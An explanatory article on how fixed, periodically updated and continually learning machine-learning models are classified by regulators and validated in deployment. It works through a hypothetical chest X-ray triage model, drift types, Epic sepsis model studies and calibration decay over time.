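# Static and Dynamic Machine-Learning Models in Deployment, and the Validation Each Requires

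## Fixed, periodically updated and continually learning models

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets by working through examples. Whoever deploys the model must decide whether and how the parameters will change after this training. A fixed model keeps the same parameters for as long as it is in service. The developer of a periodically updated model occasionally replaces them with a newly trained set. A continually learning model keeps training in service, so its parameters change with every new batch of cases. In medicine, aviation and other fields where errors injure people, this choice largely determines how to show that the model is good enough to use.

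A hypothetical hospital network uses a model to triage chest X-rays. It takes 800 images a month, and doctors eventually confirm an urgent finding in 40 of them. The model flags images for a radiologist to read first, and an urgent image without a flag waits in the ordinary queue. The network requires the model to flag at least 85% of urgent cases, and the maker expects 90%. In a typical month, the model would flag 36 of the 40 urgent cases at the expected rate and 34 at the minimum, a difference of only two patients.

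After a year the maker has 9,600 new images from the network, about 480 of them positive. Training on them might improve the model, especially if the hospitals have bought a new scanner in the meantime, but nobody would have tested the resulting model.

### The range of designs

The simplest design never changes. The maker trains the model, tests it, installs it and leaves it alone until the hospitals retire it.

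A maker can instead issue occasional releases. Engineers retrain the model away from the hospital, test it on images with known answers, and install it only if it passes. The parameters stay fixed between releases. In scheduled retraining, software handles the whole process, including the testing. For example, on the first of each month a program retrains the model on the newest images and tests it on a set kept out of training. If the score meets a preset threshold, the program installs the new version without anyone reviewing it.

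A continually learning model learns in use and has no releases. The hospitals can share one set of parameters, adjusted by cases from every site, or each hospital's copy can learn only from its own cases. Separate copies are much harder to test. In a network of four equal hospitals, each copy would receive ten positive cases a month, and after a few weeks there would be four different models to check.

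Local change need not be automatic. In a 2021 diagram in *Software as a Medical Device*, a book from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Koen Cobbaert separates two ways a medical model can change after sale. In the first, the model keeps learning without human intervention, as in software that adjusts a Parkinson's patient's medication as the disease progresses. In the second, a local copy learns in the background, and a clinician, engineer or patient decides whether to use the new state, return to an earlier one or restore the factory settings.

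Three terms cover most of the range from static to dynamic models. A *fixed model* (also called static, locked, frozen or learned) keeps the same parameters while in use. A *periodically updated model* is fixed between releases, and each new version must pass a test, run by a person or a program, before use. A *continually learning model* (also called dynamic, adaptive or learning) changes its parameters while in use, without a separate release for each version.

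### Where two regulators draw the line

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) divides AI into "learned" and "learning", depending on whether the algorithm is under the designer's direct control or adapts where it operates. Learned AI is static in the operating environment. Developers train it offline, and it goes through safety assurance before use. Learning AI is dynamic in the operating environment. Since the learning mechanism is part of the system, nobody can qualify each version separately, and the FAA concludes that the assurance has to address the learning itself.

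Five years earlier, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had made a similar-looking distinction in a non-binding discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* (2019). A "locked" algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An "adaptive" algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA splits this process into two stages. In the *learning* stage, the algorithm determines how its behaviour should change, for instance from cases added to its training database. In the *updating* stage, the new version goes into use. The process may be fully automated.

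The two schemes agree at the ends of the range but differ on the middle case, monthly retraining with an automatic test. The FAA still counts a model with frequent offline updates as learned AI, provided that each version goes through assurance, and the time this takes limits how often the maker can update. Under the FDA's wording, the same model appears adaptive because it has a defined and automated learning process and may give different outputs for the same X-ray before and after an update. The definitions classify the designs for the X-ray model roughly as follows.

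| Design | FAA (2024) | FDA (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed | Learned | Locked |
| Occasional releases that people test | Learned; each version needs its own assurance | Locked, with manual updates |
| Monthly retraining with an automatic test | Learned, if the test is enough to assure that version | Adaptive |
| Local adjustment that a person approves | Learned, if each site's version gets assurance | Adaptive |
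| Learning in use, shared or separate at each site | Learning | Adaptive |

A maker could dispute the interpretation of the middle rows, but "adaptive" in an FDA document does not by itself mean that a model learns during use. The agency has since created a scheme that lets makers update models under change plans approved in advance. Its terminology has also changed. In a later glossary, which is educational and sets no policy, the FDA describes a locked model as one whose parameters or configuration "cannot be updated". Read literally, that would exclude a model whose maker issues a new version every two years.

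Regulators have offered less guidance on models that learn in use. The FAA treats them as a research topic and suggests that they may need new rules, such as recurrent certification. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), warns that adaptive models may raise considerations it does not cover.

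### Fixed parameters, changing behaviour

Fixed parameters and repeatable output are separate properties, although both agencies tie them together. The FDA's locked algorithm returns the same result for the same input, and the FAA describes learned AI as "fixed and deterministic". A language model usually picks each word by a random draw from a list of probabilities. If the X-ray product used one to draft a note for the radiologist, the same image could produce two different notes even if the model's parameters had not changed. Even a plain classifier can vary slightly, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so an image close to the flagging threshold can be flagged on one run and not on another. A continually learning model, on the other hand, can be perfectly repeatable at any one moment. Random output makes a fixed model more laborious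 to test, because each case needs several runs instead of one, but the results still describe the model in service.

A product with fixed parameters can still change, though some people assume it can't. The simplest example is a change to the flagging threshold. In Cobbaert's diagram in the RAPS book, the user of a locked device can choose its operating point, trading the share of positives it catches against the number of false alarms. If the X-ray network raised the threshold to shorten the urgent queue, the share of positives the model catches could fall from 90% to 80% in an afternoon, without any retraining.

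Products built on language models have more parts that can change. Someone may edit the standing instructions (the prompt) or add documents to the collection from which the system retrieves text. Software agents that store notes between tasks can behave differently from week to week even when their parameters stay the same. Equipment can change too. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) examines models that predict risk from continuous glucose monitor data, where changes in the sensor can threaten safety, as can changes in the patient. The hospital equivalent is a new X-ray detector or an update to the software that sharpens its images. A test result therefore applies to the whole configuration tested: parameters, threshold, instructions, stored data and input equipment.

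### What it takes to validate the X-ray model

*Validation* here means gathering evidence that a model performs well enough for its intended use in its intended setting. Machine-learning engineers often use the word for the stage at which they compare candidate models and adjust settings. The FDA calls that stage "tuning" because "validation" has a regulatory meaning, and holds that the test data for a medical product should be independent of the data used for training and tuning. A good score on data that developers used to choose the model is weak evidence that it will perform well on new data.

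Scoring a model's output requires *labelled cases*, which are cases whose correct answer is known. For a chest X-ray, the answer might come from a panel of radiologists or from a later CT scan. Because neither is infallible, the FDA defines a reference standard as the best *available* method of establishing the truth.

The network's 85% requirement concerns *sensitivity*, the share of truly positive cases that the model flags:

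sensitivity = flagged positives ÷ all positives = 36 ÷ 40 = 90%

Only the 40 positive images each month are used to calculate sensitivity. The other 760 help measure false alarms, but not missed patients. Doctors also have to follow up the images that the model did not flag. If they confirmed only the flagged ones, the four missed patients would be left out of the denominator and the calculated sensitivity would be 100%.

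A result of 90% holds for some range of patients and equipment, called the model's *operating domain*, such as standing adults imaged on two types of scanner. Bedside images from intensive care could lie outside that domain. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) describes earlier work on pneumonia models that relied on the markers portable intensive-care machines leave on an image, instead of on the disease. Such a model can score well where the marker accompanies illness and fail where it does not.

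*Label delay* is the time between a model's output and the moment its correctness can be known. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, point out that an outcome or diagnosis may arrive days, weeks or months after the image. With a delay of two months, some 1,600 of the X-ray network's images, about 80 of them positive, lack labels at any given time, and any sensitivity figure describes the network's performance two months earlier.

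### Kinds of drift

*Drift* is change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If *x* is an image and *y* is the correct answer (urgent or not urgent), then P(x) is the distribution of images that arrive, P(y) is how common urgent findings are (40 in 800, or 5%), and P(y|x) is the probability that an image with a given appearance is urgent. Dombrowski and colleagues count any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) as drift. Since P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y), drift in this sense can come from a change in any of these factors. Others, including Kore and colleagues, define drift more narrowly as a shift in the inputs, so it is worth checking which definition a report uses before relying on its finding of no drift.

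In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the network buys scanners from a second manufacturer, and they produce images with a different contrast. The correct answer for any given image does not change, but the model may do worse because training fits it best to the kinds of image that were common in the training data. *Population* change, such as an ageing town, also alters P(x). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes this from a scanner change by adding a variable for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. Ageing changes the lungs themselves, whereas a new scanner changes only how they appear in the image.

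*Prior probability shift*, or prevalence shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same: urgent cases look as they did, but there are more of them. Suppose a bad winter doubles the network's positives from 40 to 80 in 800 images, and suppose the model wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. Before the winter it raises 36 correct flags and 76 false ones, so 32% of flags are right. During the winter it raises 72 of each, and half are right. Sensitivity has not moved from 90%, but the number of missed patients has doubled from four to eight. (P(y|x) has moved as well, by Bayes' rule. What marks this kind of drift is that P(x|y) has not.)

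In *concept shift*, the distribution of images, P(x), stays the same, but the correct answers for those images, P(y|x), change. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of certain patchy, hazy patterns on chest X-rays, which doctors would have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 but might afterwards label COVID-19 pneumonia. A fixed model trained on the earlier labels would still classify them as bacterial pneumonia.

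Researchers can produce some of these shifts one at a time. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) resampled chest X-ray collections to vary how common pneumonia was, the share of female patients, or the mix of images from two scanners. In hospitals, shifts rarely occur separately, and the pandemic brought several together. Drift does not always worsen a model's performance. Kore and colleagues examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario. They found that a method which compares images and model outputs over time detected the arrival of COVID-19, while the model's average score for ranking positives above negatives stayed roughly level.

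A mismatch can also exist on the first day of deployment. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* distinguishes drift over time from "setting drift", which occurs when a model is deployed somewhere unlike the place its training data came from. Validation before installation should detect setting drift, but it cannot detect the effect of a scanner that the hospital buys later.

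### How evidence goes out of date

Suppose the maker validates the X-ray model in January and leaves it fixed. In December the hospitals are still running the same model, but their patients, scanners and diagnostic labels may differ from January's. The faster the hospitals change, the sooner the validation evidence goes out of date, but the maker can renew it with new cases. Each month's 40 positives test the same model, so the maker can combine them across months while conditions stay stable.

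A model that updates itself every night may keep up with a new scanner that the fixed version could not have handled. But the January result applies to a model that has since been replaced. Only about 27 images arrive between versions, one or two of them positive, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. Labels take two months to arrive, so by the time a version's results can be checked, about sixty newer versions have followed it. A new version may also be worse than the one before. *Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2020) describes how new data can overwrite what a neural network learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, and the FAA warns that a system that learns in operation may degrade and weaken its original safety profile.

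Periodic updating exposes the maker to both kinds of ageing, and the schedule determines how much of each. A maker who releases a version every month has about 40 positives from live use to judge it by. With yearly releases the maker has 480, but the hospitals may have changed their scanners, their patients or their definition of an urgent case during that year.

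## Validating a model that will stay fixed

The maker of the X-ray model plans to keep it fixed for perhaps five years. When hospitals start using the model, almost everything they know about its accuracy will come from the validation test, so the maker has to settle the details of that test before running the model on any test images.

### Intended use, operating domain and pass mark

The maker first writes down the model's purpose, which is to set the order in which a radiologist reads chest X-rays of standing adults, taken on two named types of scanner. Because the radiologist eventually reads every image, a missing flag delays a diagnosis but does not prevent it. If the hospitals used the same software to send patients home without a reading, a sensitivity of 85% would leave three in twenty urgent cases undiagnosed, and the network would need a much stricter requirement. In *Assuring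 the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) likewise derive a model's requirements from those of the larger system around it. Their example is a road-sign classifier whose requirements follow from those of a self-driving car intended for the UK.

The operating domain of a fixed model has to account for future conditions. The FAA expects the developer of learned AI to consider, in the first safety assurance, the whole range of conditions the product will meet during its life. If the hospitals already plan to buy a third type of scanner in the second year, the maker should either include images from it in the first test or exclude it from the domain. A fixed model may still lose accuracy long before its planned retirement because of conditions that nobody foresaw. A chest X-ray test in early 2019, for example, could not have included COVID-19.

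An X-ray classifier takes one kind of image and returns one of two answers, whereas products that generate text accept almost any input. In a discussion paper of August 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers it impractical to test every input such a device might receive. The agency is exploring a two-stage alternative, in which benchmark tests of knowledge and safety behaviour are followed by confirmation under real or clinically representative conditions.

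Next, the maker must set the pass mark, before seeing any results. Sensitivity alone isn't enough, because a model that flags every image has a sensitivity of 100%. In *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, a paper on the statistics of diagnostic tests, a test passes only if its sensitivity and specificity both exceed minimums set in advance. Specificity here is the share of non-urgent images that the model leaves unflagged. Non-urgent images are plentiful, so the sensitivity requirement determines the size of the study.

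### Collecting the test images

Ashmore and colleagues also require the test data to be independent of the training data, which takes some care with X-rays. If one patient's March image is in the training set and her April image is in the test set, the model may score well by recognising features specific to her. The maker should therefore divide the data by patient, and preferably test on data from hospitals or months not used in training. The radiologists who supply the correct answers should not know what the model flagged.

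Consecutive images are the safest choice for estimating sensitivity, because they contain the hospitals' real mix of obvious and subtle cases. Ashmore and colleagues also allow test sets to include cases chosen to demonstrate something specific, such as images with a pacemaker in view. The maker should score those separately, since fifty hand-picked difficult images would distort the overall figure.

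The maker then runs the test once. If the model fails, the engineers go back to the data or the training. The next candidate needs new test cases, because repeated attempts on the same images make it more likely that a model will pass by chance.

### Why the test needs 283 positive cases

One month of data is not enough. A model with a true sensitivity of 85% would, by chance, flag at least 36 of the 40 positive cases in about one month out of four, and so appear to reach 90%. A longer test makes this error less likely, and the maker can calculate how long the test needs to be.

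Let n be the number of positive cases, p0 the minimum sensitivity (0.85) and p1 the expected sensitivity (0.90). The network accepts a 5% chance of passing a model whose true sensitivity is exactly p0. The maker wants the power of the test, which is the chance of passing if the true sensitivity is p1, to be 80%.

If the true sensitivity is p, the share of positives flagged varies from one test to another around p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For a reasonably large n the variation follows a bell curve. On that curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and 20% lie more than 0.842 below it. These two numbers are z_a and z_b. The pass mark c must therefore satisfy two conditions:

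c = p0 + z_a√(p0(1−p0)/n)

c = p1 − z_b√(p1(1−p1)/n)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for n gives:

n = [(z_a√(p0(1−p0)) + z_b√(p1(1−p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

n = [(1.645 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 282.1

The maker rounds up to 283 positive cases. With 5% of images positive, that means about 5,660 consecutive images, or seven months of data from the whole network. The images may already be in an archive. Otherwise, the maker has to wait for them to be collected, then about two more months for the last labels.

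To pass, a model must flag at least 251 of the 283 cases, or 88.7%. A model that flags 249, or 88%, fails even though it scores above 85%, because a model with a true sensitivity of 85% could too easily have scored that high by chance.

The calculation treats the cases as independent, so three images of the same patient should not count as three cases. It is also very sensitive to the gap between the minimum and expected performance, which is squared in the denominator. If the maker expected 88% instead of 90%, the test would need 824 positives and more than twenty months.

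A simpler formula is easy to use by mistake. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a review for researchers, gives n = Z²p(1−p)/E² for estimating a proportion to within a margin of error E. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes only 139 positive cases. That is too few to distinguish 90% from 85% reliably, because a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail the network's test about half the time.

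### Subgroups and separate hospitals

A model can pass overall and still work badly for one group of patients. Suppose 226 of the 283 positives come from one type of scanner and 57 from the other. The model flags 208 of the first group (92%) and 43 of the second (75%). Together that makes 251, which is enough to pass.

The network could require proof for each group separately, but this soon needs a large number of positive cases. The table shows how many each requirement would take, assuming a true sensitivity of 90% everywhere and four hospitals of equal size.

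| Requirement | Positive cases | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% overall | 283 | 7 months |
| At least 85% on a scanner that takes a fifth of the images | 283 from that scanner | 35 months |
| At least 85% at each hospital, with an 80% chance of passing at each | 1,132 | 28 months |
| At least 85% at each hospital, with an 80% chance of passing at all four | 1,828 | 46 months |
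| At least 80% at each hospital, with an 80% chance of passing at each | 332 | 8 months |

The third and fourth rows differ because four separate tests give a good model four chances to fail. With an 80% chance of passing at each hospital, it passes at all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising that to 80% takes 457 positives per hospital and a four-year test, by the end of which the earliest images might no longer resemble the current ones. The last row is probably the most practical choice for this network. It requires strong proof of 85% overall and sets a lower minimum at each hospital that would still expose a serious local problem.

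### Rare failures and the rule of three

Some failures are unacceptable even at very low rates. Suppose the software could attach a flag to the wrong patient's image, and the network wants evidence that this happens less than once in 10,000 images. The maker checks n images and finds no such failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the maker needs enough images to make this probability no more than 5%:

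(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For p = 1/10,000, it requires about 30,000 images without a failure, which the network would take just over three years to produce. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 images.

Even a good product can fail to meet this standard. If the true failure rate were 1 in 30,000, three times better than required, the software would process 30,000 images without a failure only 37% of the time. Someone also has to check every image, because an unnoticed failure would be counted as a success.

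The maker can test for a software fault faster by replaying archived images from other hospitals, but this is much harder when the failure affects only urgent cases. At 40 positives a month, the network would need more than sixty years to collect 30,000. Testing at a single network cannot provide enough evidence about failures that rare, so the hospitals have to rely on safeguards outside the model, such as a radiologist who reads every image.

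### One model that others can examine

Once the model passes, the maker should record the parameter file, the program that runs it, the flagging threshold, the scanner types, the test images with their labels, and the model's score for each image. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, lets anyone confirm later that the file in the hospital is the one that was tested, because changing even one parameter would almost certainly change the code.

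Such precision matters because nobody can deduce a neural network's behaviour from its design. The FAA explains that in conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each detailed requirement to a higher-level one. They cannot trace a neural network's weights in this way, so much of the evidence has to come from testing the network itself. An engineer cannot simply argue that a slightly different set of weights will perform equally well.

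Because the parameters are frozen, that evidence continues to apply to one identifiable model. A regulator can repeat the test and get the same figures, apart from small rounding differences. If a patient with a collapsed lung dies in the third year of deployment after waiting in the ordinary queue, investigators can run her image through the same model. They may find that the model flagged the image and the queue software lost the flag. If the model had changed every night, they could do this only if someone had saved the version that processed her image.

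The maker should also state in advance which changes invalidate the result. For the X-ray model, the list might look like this:

| Change after the test | Effect on the test result |
|---|---|
| New parameters | The result no longer applies, and the new version needs its own test |
| Different flagging threshold | The maker must recalculate sensitivity and specificity from the saved scores |
| New server or software library | The result still applies if the saved images produce the same outputs |
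| New scanner or image-sharpening software | The result does not cover the new images until the maker tests some |
| Use on children or bedside images | The result never covered these patients |

If the maker tries many thresholds on the test images and keeps the one with the best score, those images have become tuning data. Changing the threshold looks harmless because the maker can recalculate the result in minutes.

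### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that can damage organs. The first version was a fixed model, a regression whose coefficients did not change. Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

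Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults from December 2018 to October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63. With alerts set for scores of 6 or higher, it missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations, and about one alert in eight was correct.

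The change of hospital does not explain the whole gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

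The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study at the same hospital that shows how much the timing matters. Researchers examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included predictions from the entire stay, 62% when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they used only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was partly picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A hospital that wants an early warning needs the 53% figure and would be misled by the 87% figure.

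Performance also varies between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the first version and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). One of those studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of cases. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports the same pattern and says the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

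### Testing again at each hospital

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each health system can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

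The improvement is convincing, but the model still needs local testing. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Even with a separate threshold for each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

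The study also has limitations that hospitals should know about. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study did not test the version without local adjustment. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without a blood count result. These patients accounted for 10% to 30% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site. Because the definition of sepsis depended partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, alerts that prompted doctors to place such orders could have made the model look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

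Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally. Epic told the researchers that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, four years after the Michigan results. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier et al., 2024) proposes repeating both validation and fine-tuning during deployment to address differences between institutions. But fine-tuning changes the parameters, so the X-ray model's original result would not apply to a copy that a hospital had tuned.

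A local check of the unchanged X-ray model can be much smaller than the main test, because it only has to detect large problems. Each hospital could run the model for two months without showing anyone its flags, which would provide about 20 positive cases, and refuse to switch it on if it flagged 15 or fewer of them. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this check 4% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had fallen to 60% at that hospital would fail it 95% of the time. The check would often miss smaller losses, since a model with a true sensitivity of 80% would still pass almost two times out of three.

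## How a fixed model degrades, and how to notice

A fixed model computes the same function for as long as it is in service, so if its accuracy falls, the cause is usually a change in the hospitals that use it.

### What changes around the model

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, lists three things that can degrade a model when they change: the patients, the way staff acquire images, and clinical practice, for example when specialists revise the definition of a disease.

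A software update on an existing scanner can degrade a model's performance, just as a new scanner can. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* examined breast cancer models that use ultrasound measurements of a mass's stiffness. Some models generalised well to the updated software and others poorly. One product's success after an update is therefore little evidence that another will work after the same update.

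Models that read health records depend on when and how staff enter the data. If a ward starts recording vital signs at the end of each shift instead of at the bedside, a sepsis model will calculate its scores from older readings, even though the patients are no different. Staff may also start using a model in the wrong setting. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a readmission model that staff might run too early in a hospital stay or during an outpatient visit.

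A new disease can affect a model that predicts something unrelated to it. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) applied a monitoring rule to a fixed calculator of the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The rule raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, possibly because hospitals were operating on a different mix of patients.

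### Ranking can hold while calibration fails

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model that predicts risks must also get their size right, a property called *calibration*. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them will have the event. If the model starts to double every risk it reports, the order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same, but the hospital prepares for twice as many events as will occur.

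Statisticians often summarise calibration by fitting a line to the log-odds, where p is the predicted risk and y = 1 means that the event happened:

log-odds(y = 1) = a + b × log-odds(p)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of about 83%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of about 17%. A negative intercept usually means the model overestimates risk on average.

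A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid cancer model on patients from another area. The AUROC was excellent, at close to 0.90, but the calibration slope was 0.304, and only 61 events occurred for every 100 that the model predicted. The cause was a change of place, but a change over time can have the same effect.

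The X-ray model gives doctors a flag instead of a percentage, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose it flags every image with a score above 0.30, and an update to the scanner software lowers every score by 0.05. The AUROC stays the same because the images are still ranked in the same order, but sensitivity falls because urgent images that used to score between 0.30 and 0.35 no longer get a flag.

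### Evidence on how models age

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years of patients. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but increasingly overpredicted risk. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that in this study the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, below the 2003 rate the models had learned.

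The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A surgeon's results would therefore have looked better every year when compared with the predictions.

In the kidney study, random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models, but this may not generalise. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* cites a readmission study in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 over time, while tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

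The most quoted figure on ageing comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices with four standard types of model, making 128 pairs. Their computer simulated thousands of deployments. In each one it trained a model on a year of data up to a random date t₀, then tested it on data from dT days later and compared the mean squared error (MSE) with the error at the start:

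relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) ÷ MSE(t₀)

The researchers saw models degrade in 91% of the pairs. Some models declined slowly, some failed abruptly after performing well for a long time, and others kept a low typical error while their worst errors grew. The datasets contained no abrupt changes that might have warned a user.

The experiment covered models that predict quantities such as tomorrow's temperature. The 91% is the share of pairs that got worse, and it does not show how many became unusable, so it does not mean that 91% of deployed models will fail. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading the figure as an estimate for pathology tools, and the same caution applies to the X-ray model.

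*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical systems for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, thresholds or intended use. The table shows each measure at validation, in the first six months of use, and after that, and the usual wait for a label.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Label delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
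| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 1–4 weeks |

In the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while the AUROC barely changed. In the scan-based system, however, the AUROC fell early and ended up 0.07 lower. The study covers only four anonymous systems at one organisation, so it can't show how common such declines are. Some of the apparent overprediction might also be due to doctors acting on the scores and preventing the predicted events.

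Other research has found much less decline. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The oldest model had an AUROC of 0.852 and the newest 0.878, but the best, at 0.881, used data from 2013. However, the experiment was retrospective, and AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk.

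*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined predictions of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in several hospitals. The models' AUROCs did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to affect the models' usefulness in a decision curve analysis, which weighs correct alerts against false ones. So whether a calibration error affects patients depends on whether it moves them across the threshold at which doctors act.

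### Why a decline goes unnoticed

Labels arrive late, as the table shows, and those for the X-ray network take two months. In the meantime, the model keeps producing flags that look the same as before.

Each month's result is hard to interpret because there are so few positive cases. If the X-ray model's true sensitivity fell to 80%, it would still appear to meet the 85% requirement in 29% of months, by flagging at least 34 of 40 positives. A model with a true sensitivity of 90%, which meets the requirement, would appear to fail in 10% of months. Staff who have seen a few of these false failures may well ignore a real one.

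Averages hide local problems. Suppose that sensitivity drops from 90% to 60% on a scanner that takes a fifth of the images. Overall sensitivity falls only to 84%, and the number of missed patients rises from four a month to between six and seven. The network would need about 179 positives, or four and a half months of data, to detect the overall fall, according to the sample-size formula for the original test. If it tracked that scanner separately, it would need only roughly ten positives, which would take little more than a month to collect.

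A model's degradation can go unnoticed when nobody routinely checks for it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints, occasional audits and reports of harm. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers products that would report normal images without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's, but they can't do this if no person reads the image. The article suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images the software classifies as normal.

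A random sample of unflagged images has to be large to reveal missed urgent cases. In an ordinary month, the X-ray model leaves 688 images unflagged, four of which are urgent. A radiologist who read 100 of them at random each month would find a missed case in fewer than half of the months. Finding ten missed cases would take about 1,720 readings. The network avoids this extra work only because its radiologists already read every image.

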